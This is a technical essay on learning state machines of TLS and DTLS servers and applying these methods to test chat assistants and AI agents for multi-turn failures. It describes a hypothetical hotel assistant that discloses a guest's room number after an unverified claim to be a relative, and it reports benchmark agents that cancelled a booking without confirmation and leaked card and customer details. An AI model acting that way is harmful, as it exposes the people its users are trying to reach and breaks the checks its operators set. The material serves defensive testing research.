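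The method became better known through work on TLS, the protocol that protects most web connections. In a TLS handshake, the client and server first agree on encryption keys. Each side then sends a ChangeCipherSpec message to signal that it is switching to the new keys, and a Finished message containing a check value computed from the earlier handshake messages. If an attacker has altered any of those messages, the check values don't match. The two sides should send application data, such as a web page, only after these steps.

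In *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (2015), de Ruiter and Poll learned the state machines of nine TLS implementations. Their main alphabet for servers had eight message types, including the ordinary handshake messages, application data and a heartbeat request, which keeps a connection alive. Three special outputs stood for a timeout, a reply that the harness could not decrypt and a closed connection. The harness had to keep its own state to track the keys and when to start encrypting, but de Ruiter and Poll could reuse it for every implementation.

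They used LearnLib with a modified version of L* and the W-method at depth 2. They also changed the W-method to stop extending a test series once the server closes the connection, because every further message gets the same response. In a comparison on one server with a larger alphabet, this reduced the number of test series from 68,578 to 4,126 and the time from over four hours to 27 minutes.

De Ruiter and Poll then examined the diagrams by hand, looking for unnecessary states and unexpected routes to application data. They found new security flaws in three of the nine implementations: GnuTLS, OpenSSL and Java's built-in library, JSSE.

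In GnuTLS 3.3.8, a client could enter a set of duplicate states by sending a heartbeat request during the handshake. The server continued as normal until it received the Finished message, which it rejected. The code showed that the heartbeat had erased the server's record of earlier handshake messages, so its check value no longer matched the client's. An attacker who made both sides erase their records at the same moment could tamper with the earlier messages unnoticed, though de Ruiter and Poll thought the timing might be difficult. The developers fixed the fault in version 3.3.9, and a model learned from version 3.3.12 no longer contained the duplicate states.

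| | GnuTLS 3.3.8 | GnuTLS 3.3.12 |
|---|---|---|
| States | 12 | 7 |
| Membership queries | 1,370 | 456 |
| Test series for equivalence queries | 5,613 | 1,347 |
| Time | 45 minutes | 9 minutes |

The test series made up about 80 percent of the queries for the older version and 75 percent for the newer one, so most of the work went into checking hypotheses rather than forming them.

In JSSE, a client could leave out the ChangeCipherSpec message and still complete the handshake. The server would then accept unencrypted data on a connection that both applications treated as secure. Oracle, which maintains JSSE, released a fix in January 2015. The learned state machine had nine states both before and after the fix, so counting states would have missed the flaw, which appeared only as an extra path to application data.

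The OpenSSL flaw also involved ChangeCipherSpec. If a client sent it again after a completed handshake, the server began to use the same keys in both directions. Heartbeat requests caused a separate problem for the learner. OpenSSL saved those that arrived during the handshake and answered them all afterwards, so each request created another state. No finite state machine can describe that behaviour, so de Ruiter and Poll had to remove heartbeats from the learner's alphabet.

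De Ruiter and Poll also described what their method would miss. It sends only well-formed messages, so it would not have found Heartbleed, a flaw in how OpenSSL handled malformed heartbeat messages. It would also miss a backdoor that opens after a client sends the same message 100 times, because such a server has far more states than a depth of 2 allows for. A learned state machine describes only what a system does, so a person or a separate set of rules has to decide which behaviour is wrong. De Ruiter and Poll found it hardest to judge whether an attacker could exploit such behaviour.

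### A login bypass in an unfinished model

DTLS is a version of TLS for connections on which messages can get lost or arrive out of order. A server can't simply close the connection when it receives an unexpected message, because the message may only be late. Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues tested thirteen DTLS servers and found four serious vulnerabilities (*Analysis of DTLS Implementations Using Protocol State Fuzzing*, 2020). They used TTT, a successor to L* that needs fewer queries. The models they learned had 25 states on average, compared with 9 in the TLS study.

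The worst flaw was again in JSSE. A server can require each client to present a certificate and then a signature proving that it holds the certificate's private key. Anyone can obtain another person's certificate, so the signature is what proves identity. The researchers found that an attacker could send somebody else's certificate later than the protocol allows, leave out the signature and still complete the login, because JSSE never checked at the end of the handshake whether the signature had arrived. The hotel assistant makes a similar mistake when it treats an unverified claim as settled. The flaw also affected ordinary TLS connections, and Oracle corrected it in January 2020.

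The learner never finished its model of JSSE in any configuration. The researchers found the bypass by taking the learner's hypothesis after two days and removing every state that could no longer lead to a completed handshake. An incomplete model can't rule out other flaws, but a tester can replay a suspicious path on the real system to see whether it works. The researchers also had to configure the server to require certificates, because the bypass doesn't show up otherwise.

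Most servers took between 21,000 and 50,000 tests. The largest finished model, of a server called PionDTLS, had 66 states and took up to 113,508. But a smaller model could take more tests than a larger one. With comparable settings, GnuTLS 3.6.7 needed 87,809 tests for a model of 16 states, while OpenSSL needed 41,638 for one of 19. GnuTLS silently ignores most unexpected messages, so the learner had trouble finding further messages that would distinguish its states. A chat assistant that gives the same stock refusal in many states would cause the same problem.

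Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues found the most serious flaws in the servers with the largest models. One of these servers, Scandium, didn't check the order of handshake messages, and its models had up to 45 states. After its developers added a check, the largest model had 17 states and the reported flaws were gone. A large model can therefore be a reason to look more closely, but an implementation with a small model isn't necessarily safe, as JSSE's nine-state model from 2015 shows.

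L* and TTT both assume that a system always gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The DTLS servers sometimes appeared to give different ones, usually because a reply came too late. The researchers adjusted the waiting times for each server and altered the source code of some. When a series of messages still produced conflicting replies, they repeated it until at least 80 percent of the replies agreed, which never took many attempts.

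### Learning from live internet servers

Researchers who test a company's live server can't alter its code or see how it is configured. In *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines* (2025), Maehren, Erinola and colleagues tried the method under these conditions on 7,337 domains from bug bounty programmes, in which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws.

The researchers enlarged the alphabet in stages, from the messages of a normal handshake to as many as 60 message types. Some were messages that only a server should send. They included these because of the libssh flaw, which let a client log in by sending the server's own success message.

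The learner paused after each connection and stored every result to avoid overloading the servers. It also skipped series that could reveal nothing new, such as those that continued after a closed connection. In a laboratory test on OpenSSL with the smallest alphabet, skipping such series cut connections from 140,707 to 2,447. This and shorter waiting times cut the run from about six hours to under six minutes.

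For equivalence queries, the researchers replaced the W-method with 42,000 random series of messages for each state of the hypothesis. They added the series for a correct handshake and any that seemed to reveal a flaw. Random series are not guaranteed to expose a wrong hypothesis, even if the tester knows the number of states. The researchers chose 42,000 because, in a trial run on popular websites, fewer series had been enough to find a counterexample in 95 percent of the tests.

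The learner produced usable models for 1,304 domains, though 19 of the models were incomplete. A program then marked every path in each model that the TLS standard permits and reported any others. Most of these deviations looked harmless; for example, 465 domains ignored some unexpected messages. But 11 domains accepted two opening messages from a client and left the first one out of the final check value. An attacker could use this to insert settings into someone else's handshake without either side noticing. Two other domains had a flaw that could let an attacker decrypt data.

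Session resumption made learning much slower. TLS lets a client resume an earlier session on a new connection, so after one completed handshake, opening a new connection no longer returns the server to its initial state. The learner had to represent the same handshake twice, once with a session to resume and once without. Notes that a chatbot carries from one conversation to the next could have the same effect.

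Unreliable replies were the main obstacle. A busy website may spread its connections across several machines that run different software, and a reply can arrive after the harness has stopped waiting. When a reply contradicted a stored one, the learner sent the same series of messages seven more times, kept the most common result and restarted the algorithm with the corrected record. If contradictions continued, it also waited longer for replies.

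The learner finished with 1,285 of the 5,851 domains that supported TLS on the standard port, or 22 percent. It gave up on 4,527 in the first two stages, mostly because they exceeded a time limit of 24 or 72 hours. With the first alphabet, three quarters of the successful domains produced at most 60 contradictions, compared with at most 798 for three quarters of the unsuccessful ones. The finished models therefore come mainly from the most consistent servers, and the share of these models with flaws may not hold for the other servers.

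Voting works well when a server's real answer is fixed and errors come from the network. With a chat model, the variation often comes from the model itself, and a rare reply may be the one that matters. Suppose the hotel assistant gives out the room number in 20 percent of conversations that follow C, G, R. A majority vote over seven replies would record a refusal about 97 percent of the time, and the learned machine would contain no path to the room number.

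## Building a state model of a chat system

L* can learn a server's state machine because the server accepts a fixed list of messages, usually gives the same replies to the same sequence of messages, has few states and replies within a fraction of a second. A chat system only partly meets these conditions. A tester could still run L* on one, but this would take considerable resources, and recent work on chat systems and AI agents has mostly started from recorded conversations instead.

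### Inputs, answers and states

A tester can write down a finite list of message types, such as G (general question), C (claim to be a relative) and R (request for the room number) for the hotel assistant, but each type covers any number of sentences. If the assistant accepts "I'm her sister" but not "I'm a relative", C leads to two different states, and the learner receives contradictory replies. The tester can split C into two message types, which makes the list longer, or always send the same sentence, which limits the learned machine to that sentence. Messages also have to fit the conversation. If the assistant responds to C by asking for the guest's surname, a series that ignores the question and continues with G no longer resembles a real user's behaviour.

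Getting repeatable answers is an even bigger problem. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, and the seed fixes the random numbers used. A judge sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests received more than one verdict. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word, 5 to 12 percent still did. Larsen attributes this partly to inconsistent judging and probably also to tiny rounding differences in the hardware.

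For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, a single reply matched the verdict from many samples 90.3 percent of the time. A learner that filled 1,000 table entries from single replies would get nearly 100 of them wrong, and a wrong entry can make L* add a state that doesn't exist. The errors would also cluster by topic, because requests about copyrighted material were by far the least stable and those about self-harm were very stable. Larsen tested only isolated requests, so the rates within a conversation may differ.

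Nobody knows how many states a chat system has, because the model could respond differently after any two conversation histories. A small state machine can only approximate this behaviour, and the tester has to find out whether the approximation leaves out anything important.

### What systematic queries would cost

De Ruiter and Poll's learner needed 6,983 queries in all for GnuTLS 3.3.8. Suppose a chat system needs the same number, each query takes five turns, and the tester repeats each one twenty times because the replies vary. The total is

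6,983 × 5 × 20 = 698,300 turns.

AgentEval is a program that tests customer service agents. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that one complete round of its main tests on an airline's agent took 1,342 model calls, 9.82 million tokens and 0.86 hours. That is about 7,300 tokens and 2.3 seconds per call. At the same rates, 698,300 turns would use 5.1 billion tokens and take almost 19 days, even with only one call per turn. Many turns would need two more calls, one to word the message and one to sort the reply. Running many conversations at once would save time but not tokens.

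A large developer could afford this once, but the learned machine might be out of date as soon as somebody edited the system prompt. Twenty repeats are also too few to reveal rare disclosures reliably. They would almost always reveal a disclosure that happens 20 percent of the time, but they would have only a 64 percent chance of revealing one that happens 5 percent of the time, and an 18 percent chance of revealing one that happens 1 percent of the time.

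A larger machine would cost far more. For L#, a newer learner than L*, *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) gives a limit on the number of queries that grows in proportion to

k·n² + n·log m,

where k is the number of inputs, n the number of states and m the length of the longest counterexample. For the hotel's three message types and three states, k·n² is 27. For 50 message types and 40 states, it is 80,000. The formula also leaves out the search for counterexamples, which took most of the queries on GnuTLS.

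Lin and colleagues state that a conversational system doesn't answer the queries that active learning requires. That claim is too strong for membership queries, which need only a harness, a reset and enough repetition. TLS servers don't answer equivalence queries either, and researchers replaced those with tests. The obstacles for chat systems are the price of the queries and the noise in the responses.

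### Building a graph from recorded conversations

A tester can avoid most of this expense by using conversations that already exist, such as earlier test sessions or customer chats. Researchers call this passive inference, because the program has to work with the recordings and can't ask what would have happened after a different message. Suppose the hotel has three recordings:

| Recording | Messages | Replies |
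|---|---|---|
| 1 | G, R | Helpful answer, refusal |
| 2 | C, R | Polite reply, refusal |
| 3 | C, G, R | Polite reply, helpful answer, room number |

The first step is to label the turns, since real recordings contain sentences rather than letters. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci et al., 2026) uses a language model to do this in three passes. The language model first reads all the recordings and proposes categories, then combines categories that mean the same thing, and finally labels every step using the shortened list. The labels determine what the finished state model can show. If the list has a single label for both "polite reply" and "helpful answer", no later step can separate them.

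Next, the program arranges the labelled conversations in a prefix tree, which has one node for every opening that occurs in the recordings. The hotel's tree has seven nodes: the start, G, C, and the four longer openings G, R; C, R; C, G; and C, G, R. The tree reproduces the recordings exactly but gives no information about any other conversation.

The program therefore merges nodes that it treats as the same state. The simplest rule merges all nodes whose last reply has the same label. This turns the hotel's seven nodes into five: the start, helpful answer, polite reply, refusal and room number. The result is a directly-follows graph, which has an edge from one label to another if the second immediately followed the first in at least one recording. The method comes from process mining, a field that reconstructs business procedures from computer logs.

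Merging also adds conversations that nobody recorded. In the hotel's graph, a polite reply can lead to a helpful answer and then a refusal, although no recording contains this sequence. The model has to generalise somewhat, because one that allowed only the recorded conversations would be useless for new ones. But recordings can't show which of the added paths are real, since a missing sequence may be impossible or may just never have come up. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1967 result by Gold that no method can, in general, identify a system from examples of its behaviour alone.

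### AgentEval

Lin and colleagues used a directly-follows graph to decide where to test. They ran AgentEval on four simulated customer service agents from the public benchmark τ³-bench, for an airline, a retailer, a telecoms company and a bank, all running on the model DeepSeek-v4-flash. AgentEval could only send messages and read replies. They scored its work with an auditor, another language model that also had access to each agent's source code, policy and database.

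AgentEval begins with a discovery stage of 12 conversations of up to six turns each, or 16 of up to ten turns for the bank, whose agent offers more services. It prompts the agent to describe what it can do, completes two ordinary requests, and repeats an earlier request to check that the agent handles it consistently. For the remaining conversations, a language model reads the earlier ones and chooses something they barely covered.

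A language model then labels each reply with an activity, such as "request confirmation", and each user message with an action. Every activity becomes a node in the graph, and every edge records the user actions that led from one activity to the next. The graphs for the airline, retail and telecoms agents had between 30 and 43 nodes on average, and the bank's had 96.

AgentEval uses the nodes to look for workflow boundaries, which are points where an agent must check something before it continues. A language model writes tests that disturb the conversation at each node, for example by answering "yes" before the agent has asked for confirmation. When a test needs earlier turns, AgentEval opens a new conversation and repeats the recorded route to the node, a method called prefix replay. The wording varies because the model that plays the user adapts to the agent's replies. A separate judge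 marks the finished conversation as a pass, a fail or inconclusive.

With up to 50 of these tests per agent, AgentEval covered an average of 38.8 distinct boundaries for the telecoms agent, 42.4 for the bank, 42.6 for the retailer and 46.0 for the airline. The judge marked between 3% and 7% of correct behaviour as a failure.

Some of the faults were serious. The airline's agent cancelled a booking worth $8,872 without asking for confirmation. When a user gave the wrong details for a replacement debit card, the bank's agent revealed the card's correct last four digits, expiry date and security code. The retailer's agent refused to discuss another customer's order but disclosed that customer's user ID, city and postcode, so a judge that looked only for a refusal would have passed the response.

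The reported false-alarm rates are probably too low. Across five repetitions, the auditor accepted 81 failures as genuine, but Lin and colleagues could confirm only 43 of them by hand. If the other 38 were false alarms, the overall rate would roughly double.

The agents contained few real faults, so the researchers also planted some:

- They edited single replies in 89 recorded conversations to contain a wrong value or a skipped check. The judge noticed 74.3 of them on average.
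- They changed a policy rule in 32 copies of the agents, and AgentEval's tests exposed 28.0.
- They made a tool return or store wrong data in 29 copies, and the tests exposed 17.0. Some agents worked out the correct value from the conversation or passed the customer to a human, so the fault never clearly showed.

Lin and colleagues planted each fault where an existing test was likely to encounter it. The results therefore measure how often AgentEval recognises a fault it can reach. An unknown fault elsewhere in the system would be harder to find.

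### Does the graph help?

Lin and colleagues compared AgentEval with three versions that used the same discovery method but generated boundary tests differently. One gave the test-writing model only the recorded conversations. Another picked a random turn from those conversations for each test. The third added a written summary of the graph but didn't go through its nodes one by one.

| Distinct boundaries covered | Recordings only | Random turns | Graph summary | Full AgentEval |
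|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 36.4 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| Retail | 36.2 | 31.6 | 35.6 | 42.6 |
| Telecoms | 38.2 | 28.0 | 36.8 | 38.8 |
| Banking | 39.0 | 36.2 | 37.4 | 42.4 |
| **Confirmed faults per repetition, all four agents** | 6.4 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |

Going through the graph's nodes produced the most varied tests for every agent, but for the telecoms agent the lead over recordings alone was 0.6 boundaries, far less than the variation between repetitions. The summary alone did slightly worse than no graph for three of the four agents, so the benefit came mainly from going through the nodes.

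The bottom row totals the researchers' figures for faults confirmed by hand, and the graph's advantage there is much smaller. Random turns covered the fewest boundaries but led to almost as many confirmed faults as the full method. These numbers are too small and variable to establish that random selection is as good, but they also give little reason to think that covering four or ten more boundaries finds more faults.

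AgentEval tests whether agents follow a workflow, and Lin and colleagues did not test refusals of harmful requests. A confirmation step is easy to represent in the graph because it has a fixed place in a booking conversation, and easy for the judge to check because it leaves a visible trace. A harmful request, by contrast, could arrive after any reply, and the earlier turns that lead a model to comply may look like ordinary conversation.

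### Machines built from agent runs

Cho and colleagues built the same kind of graph from twelve public collections of AI agent runs, including coding, web browsing and customer service. They took most labels from structured records, such as the name of the tool an agent used. The resulting state machines had between 7 and 43 states.

Merging by last label always gives one state per label plus a starting state, and the collections had between 6 and 42 labels, so these small numbers are not evidence that the agents themselves have few states. A better test is whether the machine fits runs it wasn't built from. Cho and colleagues measured this as replay fitness, the share of a run's steps that the machine can follow, and it was at least 0.997 on every collection. In all eight collections tested, the machines also rejected at least 99.9 percent of the runs whose steps the researchers had shuffled,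 so they captured something about order.

The researchers then used the machines to predict which runs would fail. They scored these predictions with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing run receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means every failing run ranks above every successful one. The highest AUROC was 0.941, for a telecoms service agent, and the lowest on real runs was 0.774. On ATBench, a collection with safety labels, the AUROC was 0.894.

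Cho and colleagues made these predictions by training a classifier on measurements from each state of the machine, such as the number of visits, the length of messages, the error rate and how unusual each step was. On runs from a coding agent, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.720 using simpler statistics about the whole run. Replay fitness, which measures only how well a run fits the machine's structure, did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5.

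In three sets of customer service tasks, a state machine built from the combined runs of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered every step that each model took. This is partly because the machine was built from those same models' runs, but machines built from one model's runs still covered between 96 and 99 percent of another's steps on average. The tools and the task seem to determine most of the possible steps.

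A tester may therefore still find an old graph useful after the developer replaces the model. The new model may not be equally safe, however, because two models can take the same steps and fail at very different rates. Failure predictions transferred less well than the graph, with an average AUROC of 0.786 across models compared with 0.877 within the same model. Cho and colleagues also limit their claims to agents with structured tool calls, which provide ready-made labels that an open conversation lacks.

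### States designed by hand or found during testing

Some testers define the states themselves. *Neo* (Wang, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that eBay built to test a financial assistant for sellers. Its state has four parts: whether the next question follows up, repeats, changes the subject or starts afresh; the question's type of intent; its emotional tone; and whether the assistant passed the previous test. The tone shifts in response to the assistant's replies, and a failed test can lead to a repeated question or a change of subject. The state is mainly a plan for the simulated user, so it helps to vary the questions but reveals little about what the assistant remembers.

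In a security test, Neo caused 4 failures with 120 questions in about 30 minutes. Six human testers caused 7 with the same number of questions in about five hours. Every failure came from questions that combined several kinds of attack, and the humans asked more of these. On these questions alone, the failure rates were 17 percent for Neo and 21 percent for the humans.

Elevate, a tester for voice apps on Amazon's Alexa, builds its state model during testing (Li, Bu and colleagues, 2024, *Model-Enhanced LLM-Driven VUI Testing of VPA Apps*). A language model compares each of the app's outputs with the states found so far and either chooses one of them or creates a new state. Elevate won't merge two outputs into one state if they invite different user inputs. It then looks for an input likely to lead to a new state.

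On 50 apps, Elevate covered over 80 percent of the known states after 20 exchanges. An older tool, Vitas, reached 68 percent, and GPT-4 without a model of the app reached 45 percent. In a larger test on 4,000 apps, Elevate's coverage was about 15 percent higher than Vitas's. States counted as known only if at least one of the compared tools had found them, and the count used Elevate's own grouping of outputs into states, so the true coverage may be lower. Still, the comparison with plain GPT-4 suggests that keeping a record of visited states helps a tester avoid repeatedly returning to them.

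### How a graph can hide the failure

The hotel assistant gives out the room number when the user sends C, G, R, but refuses when the user sends only G, R. In both conversations, the reply just before R is a helpful answer to a general question, so a graph whose state is the last reply puts the safe and unsafe histories in the same state.

Suppose the hotel has 100 recordings. In 95 of them the user sends G, R and gets a refusal, and in five the user sends C, G, R and gets the room number. The graph shows that a request for the room number after a helpful answer leads to disclosure 5 percent of the time. This looks like a random lapse, but the system never discloses the number after G alone and always does after C, G. A tester who replays the shortest route to "helpful answer" will send G, then R. The system will refuse in all 20 repetitions, and the tester may dismiss the five disclosures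 as a fluke or a labelling mistake.

AgentEval's graph has this weakness because its nodes are labels for the agent's latest reply. The model that writes its tests also gets the full recordings and might detect the difference, but the graph wouldn't show it. Elevate's check might not help either, since the same messages could follow an answer about breakfast whether or not the user has claimed to be a relative.

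### Longer memory

Defining the state by a fixed number of recent replies doesn't solve the problem, because the assistant goes on treating the claim as settled however many general questions follow. Using the last two replies separates C, G ("polite reply, helpful answer") from G ("start, helpful answer"). But it doesn't separate C, G, G from G, G, because both end in two helpful answers. Using the last three replies fails after one more general question, and any longer fixed length eventually fails in the same way.

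Research on AI agents has found little benefit from tracking earlier steps as well as the current one. In *Taxi* (2026), knowing an agent's current behaviour reduced the uncertainty about its next one from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Knowing the previous behaviour as well removed at most another 0.02 bits. Cho and colleagues found that adding the previous step to some of their measurements lowered the average AUROC by 0.021.

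These averages are poor evidence about rare failures. A system might disclose a room number at only one step in a thousand. If the earlier history determined which of two equally likely outputs the system gave at that step, and made no difference elsewhere, it would reduce uncertainty by only 0.001 bits per step on average.

Another option is a state that accumulates. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read so far, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its latest action can be undone. The first two values never go down, so an agent that read a password ten steps ago remains in a high-risk state. For the hotel, a flag could similarly record whether the user has ever claimed to be a relative. It would distinguish C, G, G from G, G, however long the conversation.

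The flag still isn't quite right for the hotel. When the assistant refuses R immediately after a claim, it drops the claim, so C, R, G is a safe history. A flag that never resets would put that history in the same state as C, G, which is unsafe. A hand-made rule like this is only as accurate as the tester's guess about what the system remembers.

Dhodapkar and Pishori used their states to warn of violations in 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet. The current state alone predicted the next state correctly 75.3 percent of the time. Adding one earlier state raised this to 81.6 percent, and adding two raised it to 83.6 percent. But giving the monitor one extra state of memory did not help it catch more violations. Both versions detected 94.7 percent of them, with false alarms on 11.8 percent of the safe runs. This is weak evidence about the value of memory, because the type of task almost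 determined whether a run contained a violation. By the paper's counts, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task would have done about as well, catching 180 of the 186 violating runs and wrongly flagging 20 of the 171 safe ones.

### Splitting states by what happens next

A program can also merge histories by their futures instead of their pasts, which is closer to the definition of a state. The algorithm Alergia, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use in ATLAS, starts from the prefix tree and merges two nodes only if the recordings that continue from them look statistically alike. They point out that Alergia can recover states that the labels don't show. In the hotel example, it could keep the histories G and (C, G) apart because different replies follow R in each.

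This takes enough recordings of both histories. If conversations passed through two nodes n₁ and n₂ times, and a particular step came next f₁ and f₂ times, Alergia keeps the nodes apart when

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| > √(½ ln(2/ε)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂).

The setting ε controls how strict the test is, and Cho and colleagues used 0.005. Suppose R always comes next. If the assistant always discloses after the unsafe history and never after the other, Alergia needs 12 recordings of each to tell the two histories apart. If the assistant discloses only 20 percent of the time after the unsafe history and still never after the other, Alergia needs about 300 of each. With fewer, it merges the two histories and averages their disclosure rates, which hides the failure.

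Stricter merging rules can produce too many states. The k-Tails algorithm merges nodes only if they have the same possible futures for k steps. For the airline runs that Cho and colleagues studied, merging by last label gave 18 states, k-Tails with one step gave 38, and k-Tails with two steps gave 732. The 732-state machine also followed only 77 percent of the steps in new runs. With so many states, most have too few recordings to support any estimate.

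If the recordings include known failures, the tester can use them to find states that need splitting. Cho and colleagues compared what successful and failing runs did next from each state. Adding these measurements to a simple failure predictor raised AUROC by up to 0.15, though it made no difference for some collections. In the hotel example, the comparison would identify "helpful answer", because every failing conversation goes from there to the room number and every safe one to a refusal. The tester would then know to look at what came earlier. This works only for failures that have been recorded at least once.

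### Signals from inside the model

A developer, or anyone testing an open model, can also look at the model's activations, which may differ even when two replies look the same. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) compared three open models' replies over a conversation with their activations. The models refused a question about 90 percent of the time if they had refused the previous one, but only 30 to 33 percent of the time if they had answered it. Flattery and factual errors also persisted, but less strongly. The more a behaviour persisted, the further apart the activations with and without it tended to be, with a correlation of 0.78.

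The result suggests that labels on visible replies carry some information about the model's internal condition, which helps testers who don't have access to it. But the persistence may come partly from the order of the questions. Neighbouring questions were deliberately similar, and a model that refuses one will often refuse a similar one anyway. Shuffling the questions weakened the effect. The study also didn't test whether activations can separate two histories that end in the same ordinary answer, which the hotel's tester needs to do.

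A tester who can still send messages to the system can check a merged state by sending the same next message after every recorded route into it. The hotel's recordings contain two routes to "helpful answer": G alone and C followed by G. Adding R to each gives conversations of two and three turns, so twenty repetitions of both take 100 turns. If the assistant refuses after one route and discloses after the other, the tester splits the state. This check takes fewer turns than L*, which makes such comparisons throughout the machine, because the tester makes them only where the graph has joined different histories. The check covers only the recorded routes, so it would not test a claim that no recorded user made.

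## Generating sequences of turns to test

Recorded conversations contain only what earlier users wrote. To test anything else, a tester has to generate new sequences of messages. With k message types and L turns, there are kᴸ possible sequences, and as L grows there are soon too many to send, even for the hotel assistant. The table gives the number of sequences for the hotel's three message types and for a system with ten. A sequence counts as disclosing if the assistant gives out the room number at any turn.

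| Turns | Sequences of 3 message types | Of these, sequences that disclose | Sequences of 10 message types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 27 | 1 (3.7%) | 1,000 |
| 4 | 81 | 8 (9.9%) | 10,000 |
| 5 | 243 | 42 (17.3%) | 100,000 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 31,416 (53.2%) | 10 billion |

The only failing sequence of three turns is C, G, R. Of the eight failing sequences of four turns, three begin with C, G, R, and in the other five the disclosure happens at the last turn, as in G, C, G, R.

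A tester who picked three-turn sequences at random would need 27 conversations on average, or 81 turns, to see a disclosure. With ten-turn sequences, the tester would need only about 19 turns. But longer sequences help here only because the hotel assistant never drops a claim it has treated as settled. A language model that has refused several times tends to keep refusing, so using long random conversations may be less effective on a real system.

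### Walking a model

If the tester has a state machine, a program can plan routes through it. The easiest goal is to visit every state. For the hotel, the conversation C, G does this in two turns, but it reveals nothing because the tester never sends R in the unsafe state.

Covering all nine transitions takes one conversation of ten turns: G, R, C, C, R, C, G, G, C, R. The conversation repeats one transition, and the assistant discloses at the last turn. Covering every pair of consecutive transitions takes at least three conversations. The tester has to try three different messages right after the assistant enters s2, and the assistant can enter s2 only once per conversation because it never leaves that state.

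These routes come from the correct machine, which already shows the disclosure. They are useful for retesting the assistant after someone changes its prompt or model. A tester who starts from the hotel's policy has a much simpler machine, with one state in which the assistant refuses every R. One message of each type covers its transitions, and the nine two-turn conversations cover all pairs. The assistant passes all of these tests. With the policy machine, the tester is certain to find the failure only if the tests cover every series of three transitions.

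Some chatbots come with a more detailed model. Developers who use Google's Dialogflow define the paths a conversation may take, and *Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots* (2025) presents a tool that writes test conversations to cover those paths. The tool outperformed two existing tools on seven chatbots. A chatbot that runs on a language model usually has no such list.

### Sampling sequences and altering recorded ones

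A grammar is a set of rules for well-formed sequences, such as "a booking needs a date before a confirmation". A Markov model gives the probability of each next message, given the current state or the last few messages. A program can generate any number of sequences from either. The tester has to write the grammar by hand, or estimate the model's probabilities from recorded conversations.

Realistic probabilities make rare failures hard to find. Suppose 80 percent of the hotel's messages are G, 5 percent are C and 15 percent are R, each independent of the last. The sequence C, G, R then occurs in about one in 167 three-turn conversations, compared with one in 27 if all three types are equally likely. A realistic generator is better, however, for estimating how often ordinary users encounter a failure.

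Choosing evenly at each step doesn't give even coverage either, because the walk visits some states far more often than others. Fainman, Kadlecová and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Turnslide* when they generated conversations to train tool-using models. They calculated separate probabilities for each state so that every tool would appear about equally often overall. Their state machine also kept the sequences valid. In a simulated car, for example, the engine could start only after the doors were locked and the brake was pressed. A tester would sometimes want invalid sequences, since a system may fail when a user skips a required step.

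Mutation starts from a recorded session and changes it. *Model-Based Security Testing* (2012) describes moving, removing, repeating or inserting messages, or changing their type. Testers can also join the beginning of one session to the end of another. Mutation requires recordings that are already close to a failure, but it doesn't require a model of the system.

Inserting one message anywhere in the safe recording C, R gives seven different conversations, one of which is C, G, R. The same is true of the safe recording G, R. One test in seven therefore finds the failure, compared with one in 27 for random three-turn sequences. A tester could also find it by swapping the first two messages of G, C, R, or by putting the C from one recording before the G, R from another. Inserting one message into a recording of G, G cannot find it, because both C and R are missing.

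### Covering the orders of a few messages

*Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) introduced a way to test the effects of event order without running every possible order. In a sequence covering array, each test contains every event exactly once. For any t events, each possible order of those events appears in at least one test, possibly with other events in between.

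For t = 2, two tests are always enough, one with the events in any order and one with that order reversed. In the hotel example, these could be G, C, R and R, C, G, and both pass. For t = 3 and only three message types, the tester needs all six orders, including C, G, R.

The savings appear when there are more message types. *Testing Event Sequences*, a page by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists how many tests a simple algorithm needs.

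| Events | All possible orders | Tests for every order of 3 events | Tests for every order of 4 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 8 | 29 |
| 6 | 720 | 10 | 38 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 14 | 72 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 22 | 134 |
| 50 | 3.0 × 10⁶⁴ | 34 | 214 |

The algorithm generates many random orders and keeps the one that covers the most new combinations. It then adds the reverse of that order, which covers just as many. The number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of events.

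If the hotel had ten message types, 14 ten-turn conversations would include at least one with C before G before R. That conversation would disclose the room number unless one of the other seven message types cancelled the claim. The tests would take 140 turns, compared with 3,000 for sending all 1,000 three-turn sequences. With 50 message types, however, each conversation would need 50 turns, and a failure could come from the length rather than the order.

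The method relies on a pattern NIST found in failure reports. When a failure involved a sequence of events, it generally depended on whether one event had happened at some point before another, not on whether the two were adjacent. The reports concern conventional software, so the pattern may not hold for language models.

Real systems also forbid some orders of steps. Kuhn and colleagues tested a system in which operators connected five devices to a laptop. Its eight steps had 40,320 possible orders, of which about 7,000 were valid and distinct. The team started with 12 tests for seven of the steps and rearranged those that broke a rule, such as running a scan before opening the application. The tests found several errors that tests covering only pairs of steps would have missed.

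A sequence covering array can't find a failure that needs the same message twice, such as a request that the assistant refuses once and then grants. An ordinary covering array can, because it treats each turn as a position that any message type may fill. Any t positions must then contain every combination of types in at least one test. For four-turn hotel conversations and t = 2, these nine tests are enough:

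- G, G, G, G
- G, C, C, R
- G, R, R, C
- C, G, C, C
- C, C, R, G
- C, R, G, R
- R, G, R, R
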